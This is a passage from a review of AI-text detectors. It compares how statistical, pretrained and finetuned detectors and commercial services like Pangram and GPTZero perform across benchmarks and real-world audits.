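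CEAID's statistical detectors, which also ran on mGPT, may have performed poorly because the model had too little training in the languages tested. The two mGPT rows provide a test of this explanation. Further training on Kazakh raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUC from 0.81 to 0.85 but left its TPR at about 10%. The overall ranking improved, but the detector still didn't separate the most machine-like human texts from the machine-generated ones.

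The finetuned detectors rank texts almost perfectly, but their default threshold of 0.5 is badly placed. At that threshold, mDeBERTa flagged 7.6% of human test passages and 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words. Ozaman attributes part of the higher rate on short passages to the training data, in which 18.5% of machine texts but only 0.5% of human texts had fewer than 120 words, so the detector learned to associate short texts with machines. Recalibrating on unseen human text reduced false positives from 76 per 1,000 passages to 8 (95% interval 1 to 37) and lowered the TPR by only about one percentage point. On the four unseen generators, however, the TPR fell from 95% to 84%.

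Much of the finetuned detectors' lead may come from features that have little to do with authorship. Ozaman trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on 23 surface statistics such as the rates of punctuation and digits. It caught 78.8% of machine texts, more than any statistical detector, though at a realised FPR of 2.2%. The human passages are extracts from longer pages, while the machine ones are complete compositions, so a classifier can tell them apart partly by form and genre. Ozaman therefore treats the near-perfect AUCs as an upper limit for real submissions.

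The lead disappeared on text by KazLLM and Sherkala, two unseen generators that developers had adapted to Kazakh. The finetuned mDeBERTa caught 87 of their 160 test passages, and Binoculars with Gemma caught 99. The difference could be due to chance, especially since mDeBERTa's result depends heavily on the exact threshold. But the two detectors miss different texts, and Binoculars caught 44% of the passages by these generators that mDeBERTa missed.

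Ozaman therefore built a detector that flags a text if either a finetuned mDeBERTa or Binoculars does, with their thresholds set jointly. It caught 61% of the text by KazLLM and Sherkala, compared with 53% for the finetuned mDeBERTa alone. But its TPR on the training generators fell from 99% to 85%.

Kazakhstan is moving from the Cyrillic to a Latin alphabet. At their calibrated thresholds, both mDeBERTa and Binoculars detected none of the machine text transliterated into Latin letters. Converting it back to Cyrillic restored mDeBERTa's TPR to 99%.

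The human texts are the weakest part of the study. Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 of 52 sampled human passages to be sound. Most of the others had broken or missing text or read like machine translation. The false-positive rates therefore apply to uncleaned web text and may not match the rates for student essays.

### Statistical and finetuned detectors in eight languages

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DetectRL-X*, compared statistical detectors with classifiers that they trained on their benchmark. It has eight languages, six domains and four generators, all newer than CEAID's. They set thresholds at a 1% FPR on the training data and report macro-F1 on the test data. If the test set has equal numbers of human and machine texts and the realised FPR is also 1%, a TPR of t gives

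macro-F1 = ½ [2t / (1.01 + t) + 1.98 / (2.99 − t)]

On this formula, a detector that catches nothing scores 33% and one that catches everything scores 99.5%. The two finetuned detectors score exactly 99.5%.

| Detector | Macro-F1, familiar text | Implied TPR | Macro-F1, new domains | Macro-F1, new languages | Macro-F1, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (finetuned) | 99.5% | 100% | 90.9% | 95.7% | 63.9% |
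| XLM-RoBERTa (finetuned) | 99.5% | 100% | 85.0% | 88.4% | 64.1% |
| BiScope | 83.7% | 69% | 74.0% | 62.1% | 37.6% |
| Binoculars (statistical) | 59.8% | 30% | 58.4% | 60.5% | 41.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (statistical) | 42.4% | 9% | 43.1% | 43.7% | 36.7% |

The implied TPRs apply only to familiar text. On new domains or languages, the actual FPR may have differed from 1%, so a lower macro-F1 could mean more false positives, more misses or both.

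BiScope is the most informative detector in the table because it falls between the statistical and finetuned kinds. Like a finetuned detector, it learns from labelled texts, but it does so by training a small classifier on measurements of a language model's token predictions, which resemble a statistical detector's features. Its implied TPR of 69% is a little over halfway from Binoculars to the finetuned detectors. This suggests that training on the benchmark explains a large part of the finetuned detectors' lead, and that learning features from the text explains much of the rest. However, BiScope loses more accuracy than Binoculars does on new languages.

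The finetuned detectors keep a large lead on new domains in DetectRL-X, whereas the mDeBERTa detector that Macko and colleagues tested on outside datasets failed completely. This is probably because text from a new domain in DetectRL-X still comes from the same four generators and the same production process, while the outside datasets differed in domain, generators and production process all at once.

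Some of the results for statistical detectors need caution. Wu and colleagues give one detector, Revise-Detect, a macro-F1 of 0 on familiar text, which would require it to misclassify every text. Another, DetectLLM-LRR, scores 18%, also too low for a detector with an FPR of 1%. Their figure for Binoculars is also hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that Binoculars caught only 9% of the machine texts in the English part at a 5% FPR. The two teams may have used different scoring models or samples.

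Finetuned detectors still did best when Wu and colleagues added a third class, human text that a language model had polished, expanded or condensed. But mDeBERTa's macro-F1 then fell to 61% on new domains and 59% on new languages, so its near-perfect results depend on each text being written entirely by a human or entirely by a model.

### Statistical and pretrained detectors on unfamiliar text

*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven detectors, all built by other teams. The researchers chose datasets and generators that none of the detectors' developers had used for training or evaluation. The generators were GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. The seven tasks ranged from answering questions to writing code, and three included Spanish, French and Chinese as well as English.

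| Detector | Kind | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | statistical | 0.85 | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | statistical | 0.84 | 49% | 61% | 68% |
| LogRank | statistical | 0.78 | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| PHD | statistical | 0.68 | 8% | 23% | 37% |
| Wild (trained on MAGE) | pretrained | 0.68 | 11% | 19% | 29% |
| RADAR | pretrained | 0.60 | 5% | 15% | 27% |
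| T5Sentinel | pretrained | 0.52 | 3% | 9% | 14% |

All four statistical detectors beat all three pretrained ones at a 5% FPR. As in CEAID, the two best, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, do much better at that threshold than their AUCs suggest. The bell-curve model predicts TPRs of 43% and 41%, respectively.

The human and machine texts differed in length. The human code samples averaged about 4,500 tokens and the machine ones about 490. Tufts and colleagues acknowledge that the longer human texts may have made low false-positive rates easier to achieve.

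They also ran the statistical detectors with other scoring models and found little change, except that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse with GPT-2 Medium, the oldest of the models. Ozaman found large differences between scoring models. Language may explain the disagreement, since all of these models were trained on plenty of English but vary greatly in how well they handle Kazakh.

Pretrained detectors can rank first on some kinds of text. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten statistical and seven pretrained detectors in *C-HAT-Bench*, using Chinese text from six recent generators. When the generators continued a short human opening, a pretrained BLOOMZ-3B classifier had an AUC of 0.98, ahead of 0.90 for SpecDetect, the best statistical detector. When the generators lightly rewrote a whole human text, BLOOMZ fell to 0.67 and SpecDetect to 0.76. The human source texts and the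 generators were the same in both tests, so the order changed because the machine's part in the writing changed.

### Matching the labels to CEAID's three kinds

These studies use the same labels for different kinds of detector, so readers can't match detectors across studies by label. RAID uses "neural" for classifiers trained elsewhere, while DetectRL-X uses it for classifiers trained on the benchmark itself. Yang and colleagues use "supervised" for classifiers that others have trained. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) use it in *TSM-Bench*, a benchmark of Wikipedia editing, for classifiers that they finetuned themselves.

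The term "zero-shot" is also used inconsistently. Most researchers use it for statistical detectors, but *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies it to RADAR, a trained classifier, because RADAR was not trained on the benchmark being used. *WaveDetect* (2026) lists RADAR as a "supervised baseline". The 1-800-SHARED-TASKS entry in the RAID contest is also a trained classifier, and it has "zero-shot" in its name for the same reason. Wu and colleagues call BiScope "neural", while Quaremba and colleagues call it "zero-shot".

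The table sorts the results into CEAID's three kinds, whatever label each team used, and gives the best TPR of each kind.

| Comparison | FPR | Statistical | Pretrained | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macko and Kopal, CEAID | 5% | 41% | 15% | 90% |
| RAID in 2024 | 5% | 80% | 71% | not tested |
| RAID contest in 2025 | 5% | 79% | 66% | 99% |
| Tufts and colleagues | 5% | 67% | 19% | not tested |
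| Ozaman, training generators | 1% | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| Wu and colleagues, implied | 1% | 30% | not tested | 100% |

The 30% in the last row is for Binoculars. Another of Wu and colleagues' detectors, GECScore, has an implied TPR of 33%, but it measures how much a grammar corrector changes a text, so it does not fit CEAID's definition of a statistical detector.

TSM-Bench covers all three kinds but reports accuracy, so its results don't fit in the table. Quaremba and colleagues tested detectors on text from tasks Wikipedia editors use generators for, such as summarising an article or making a sentence neutral. Compared with tests on generic prompts, accuracy fell by up to 32% for the detectors they call zero-shot, 20% for the off-the-shelf ones and 10% for the finetuned ones. The off-the-shelf group includes Binoculars, a statistical detector, so the first two figures don't separate statistical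 from pretrained detectors. Detectors finetuned on the editing tasks also worked on generic text, but those finetuned on generic text did not work well on the editing tasks.

The finetuned detector scores highest in every row that includes one, and it was always tested on the sources and generators that supplied its training texts. The best statistical result ranges from 41% to 80% at 5% FPR, so how far finetuned detectors lead depends at least as much on how hard the benchmark is for statistical detectors as on how good the finetuned ones are.

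## Audits of detectors as people use them

People often check text for AI use with a commercial service such as Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai. These services are pretrained detectors, because the company trains the detector and customers use it unchanged. The three pretrained detectors in CEAID were older public models, and the best caught only 15% of machine texts at a 5% FPR. Audits of commercial services on text that the companies did not supply can show whether pretrained detectors are weak in general or only those three were.

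### Old and new pretrained detectors on the same texts

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length. For comparison, the paper also tested OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 text.

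They first applied the same thresholds, including 0.5, to every detector. They then tuned a threshold for each detector and genre on the test texts themselves, choosing the one with the largest gap between TPR and FPR. Finally, they capped the FPR at several levels, including 5%. The table averages their results over the four generators and weights the tuned results by the size of each genre.

| Detector | Human flagged at 0.5 | AI missed at 0.5 | Human flagged, tuned | AI missed, tuned | TPR with FPR capped at 5% |
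|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 18.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 95% | 1.1% | 57% | 14% | 2.2% |

The last column uses the same measure as CEAID. On the same texts, three pretrained detectors catch nearly all the AI-generated ones and a fourth does worse than guessing, so CEAID's low figures do not represent pretrained detectors as a whole.

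The choice of threshold matters most for Originality.ai. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts, but its scores still ranked those texts above nearly all the human ones. The best threshold for novels was 0.003. A customer who kept to 0.5 would miss many texts that the detector can distinguish from human writing. To get the tuned results, they would need labelled texts from each genre.

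GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because nearly all its scores lie close to 0 or 1. When Jabarian and Imas capped the false-positive rate at 0.5%, GPTZero caught no AI-generated passages, which suggests that human and AI-generated passages tied for its top score, as in CEAID's Slovenian results. At that cap, Pangram still caught 99.8% and Originality.ai 90%.

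The 95% false-positive rate that Jabarian and Imas report for RoBERTa looks like a mistake. Dugan and colleagues found that OpenAI's RoBERTa-base detector flagged about 7% of RAID's human texts at a threshold of 0.5. Jabarian and Imas may have used the probability of the wrong class. Reversing their scores would give a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of about 1% at that threshold, so the detector would be useless on their texts either way.

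Errors rose as texts got shorter. With tuned thresholds, Pangram made no errors on novels and résumés. On reviews, which average about 80 to 130 words, it flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 0.5% of machine ones, while GPTZero flagged 1.9% and missed 3.5%. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram missed about 2% of machine texts and GPTZero about 9%, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. CEAID's social-media posts, which make up half of its test, are shorter still and therefore harder than anything in this audit.

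The audit was also easy for detectors in other ways. Some of the human novel excerpts contain no full stops, which would immediately identify them as human. The machine texts came from a plain request for a clear, human-like passage, and nobody seems to have removed failed attempts, since one of the machine texts in the appendix is Claude's refusal to write an offensive joke. These flaws matter less for the blogs and reviews, where Pangram's AUC was still at least 0.997.

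### Default verdicts on harder texts

Most customers see only a verdict, such as "AI", "human" or "mixed", and never the threshold behind it. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested these default verdicts on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

Epoch AI used three newer generators, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write the machine passages. It showed the generator five passages by one of the authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then used a prompt of a few words to ask the same generator for a piece on the same topic. The two sets therefore cover the same topics in different styles.

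| Detector | Human flagged (of 495) | Plainly prompted AI missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 | 29 |

The detectors caught almost all the plainly prompted text but missed 13% of the imitations overall. Science was the hardest genre for all three, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. The near-perfect results of Jabarian and Imas therefore apply to text from simple prompts. Text is harder to detect when the generator has samples of a person's writing.

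Zero false positives in 495 passages would put the true FPR below 0.6% with 95% confidence if the passages were independent. But each of the 99 authors supplied five passages. If a detector tends to treat all of an author's passages alike, the sample is closer to 99 independent texts, and the upper limit rises to about 3%.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had a larger set of human texts, of a kind that institutions do screen. They ran GPTZero and Pangram on the essays of 7,462 applicants to an American master's programme. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero gave at least one high-confidence "AI" verdict to 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram gave at least one "AI" verdict to 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants.

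These rates are per applicant, and each applicant submitted at least five essays. If errors on different essays were independent, a rate of 0.8% per applicant would correspond to about 0.16% per essay, and a detector with a 5% FPR per essay would flag 23% of honest applicants who submitted five.

GPTZero's low FPR per essay rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts. Removing headers, essay questions and formatting marks changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI.

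Other audits treat mixed verdicts differently. Epoch AI counts a "mixed" verdict on fully machine-written text as a miss; counting it as a detection would cut Pangram's misses on imitations from 10% to 6%. Rajendhran and colleagues flag a text if the share Pangram labels AI-written plus half the share it labels AI-assisted is at least 0.5. Pangram's miss rates may therefore not be comparable across audits.

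Real texts from after 2022 make poor tests of false positives, because nobody knows which ones were written with AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts at a threshold of 0.5. Neither detector flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero flagged 9%.

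The share of recent abstracts that Pangram flagged ranged from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Greater use of AI by recent theology authors fits these results better than Karr and colleagues' explanation, which is that the detector's error rate varies by field. Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, and an FPR of 27% would have produced about 20 false positives among them.

Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts for the same articles. Pangram missed 3% of these and GPTZero missed 15%. When Gemini only reworked the existing abstract, Pangram missed between 20% and 36%, and GPTZero missed more than half. Whether flagging a reworked abstract counts as an error depends on the institution's rules.

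### A 1% threshold on old web pages

The largest audit is part of a study by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) of how much of the web comes from AI, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They scored 5.1 million pages, dating from 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used an openly released Pangram detector and, on pages with English text, Binoculars with Falcon. The Pangram detector has the same base model as CEAID's best detector, Llama-3.2-3B, but it counts as pretrained here.

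One audit set detector thresholds at a 1% false-positive rate on human-written benchmark texts, then counted flags on web pages from before 2022. The web had very little AI-generated text then, so nearly every flag was a false positive.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
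| English only, 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Binoculars and the open Pangram model both flagged several times more human text than their thresholds were set to allow. Binoculars did worst on short texts, as it did in Janga and Zhan's experiments. The Pangram model's false positives cluster on particular sites, which suggests that it responds to page templates as well as prose.

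Visokay and colleagues used a commercial version, Pangram 4, to check that these pages were human-written. It flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. Its FPR on ordinary web pages was thus about 0.01%, without any adjustment for such pages.

The commercial detector also did best on machine text. The overlaps between detectors reported by Visokay and colleagues imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of their RAID sample, compared with 73% for Binoculars and 72% for the open model. On benchmark texts in languages other than English, Pangram 4 caught 71%, the open model 36% and Binoculars 15%. CEAID ranked statistical detectors above pretrained ones, but the order reverses when the pretrained detector is a current commercial one.

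To estimate how much of the web is machine-written, Visokay and colleagues have to correct for both kinds of error. If a share θ of pages comes from AI, then

share flagged = θ · TPR + (1 − θ) · FPR

and so

θ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the open Pangram model flagged 25% of a set of English pages. With an FPR of 4.5% and a TPR of 72.5%, the estimated share of AI pages would be (25 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 30%. The estimate is higher than the share flagged because missed AI pages would outnumber falsely flagged human pages.

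Their statistical model applies this relation to both detectors at once. It uses the old pages to estimate separate false-positive rates by language, text length, type of site and the site's position in the web's network of links. It takes true-positive rates from labelled benchmarks, allows both rates to shift once after 2021, and carries the uncertainty into the result. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

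The false-positive rate in this correction is well supported because it comes from the same kind of pages that the estimate covers. The true-positive rate is less well supported because there are no labelled machine-written web pages to check it on. In the fitted model, Binoculars' TPR on web pages is within about six percentage points of its FPR, which would make it nearly useless there, even though its TPR on RAID is 73%. Either Binoculars fails on recent web text or the model relies too heavily on the open Pangram detector.

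The correction also works only for large collections. It can show that a tenth of a set of essays was AI-generated, but it can't show which of the flagged students wrote their own.

### Hidden training data and changing products

Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai do not publish their full training data, so auditors cannot tell how closely a test text resembles it. Jabarian and Imas drew their human passages from six public datasets, which the companies could have trained on. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID. But RAID is also public, and Pangram's entry in the 2025 contest was trained on it. If a company has trained on a benchmark's sources, its product resembles a finetuned detector on that benchmark, even though the auditors did not train it.

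Visokay and colleagues could check for overlap between the benchmarks and the open Pangram model's training data, because those data are known. The model's TPR on fully AI-generated English text was 90% across all the benchmarks, but 72.5% without the one that shared a source with its training data. No one can make the same correction for the commercial products. Old web pages and private admissions essays are better evidence on false positives, since companies are less likely to have trained on them.

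Two detectors with very low error rates in tests can still disagree about real texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include Pangram staff, compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, of which Pangram had labelled 500 AI and 500 human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the 500 "AI" articles human. If Pangram had been right about all 500 and GPTZero had missed only 1.4% of machine text, as in Jabarian and Imas's audit, GPTZero would have labelled about seven of them human. It is not known whether AI or a human wrote each article, so this comparison cannot show which detector was wrong.

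The products also change, and these audits cover at least five versions of Pangram, from version 2 to version 4. GPTZero caught 66.5% of the machine texts in RAID at a 5% FPR in 2024 and 98.6% of those in Jabarian and Imas's audit a year later, but the texts differed as well as the product, so the cause of the rise is unclear. Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human fiction in Epoch AI's audit and about 0.3% of the novels in Jabarian and Imas's at the tuned threshold. The cause of that gap is also unclear, because the version, the threshold and the fiction all differed.

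Most of the audited text is English. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports an 8% FPR for Originality.ai on Arabic articles, and the public detectors that Ozaman ran on Kazakh were useless at a 1% FPR. Pangram 4's 71% on other languages is more encouraging, but that benchmark includes only one of CEAID's seven languages, German, and all of its machine text comes from 2023 generators. We still don't know how well commercial detectors would do on CEAID's Czech news or Croatian posts.
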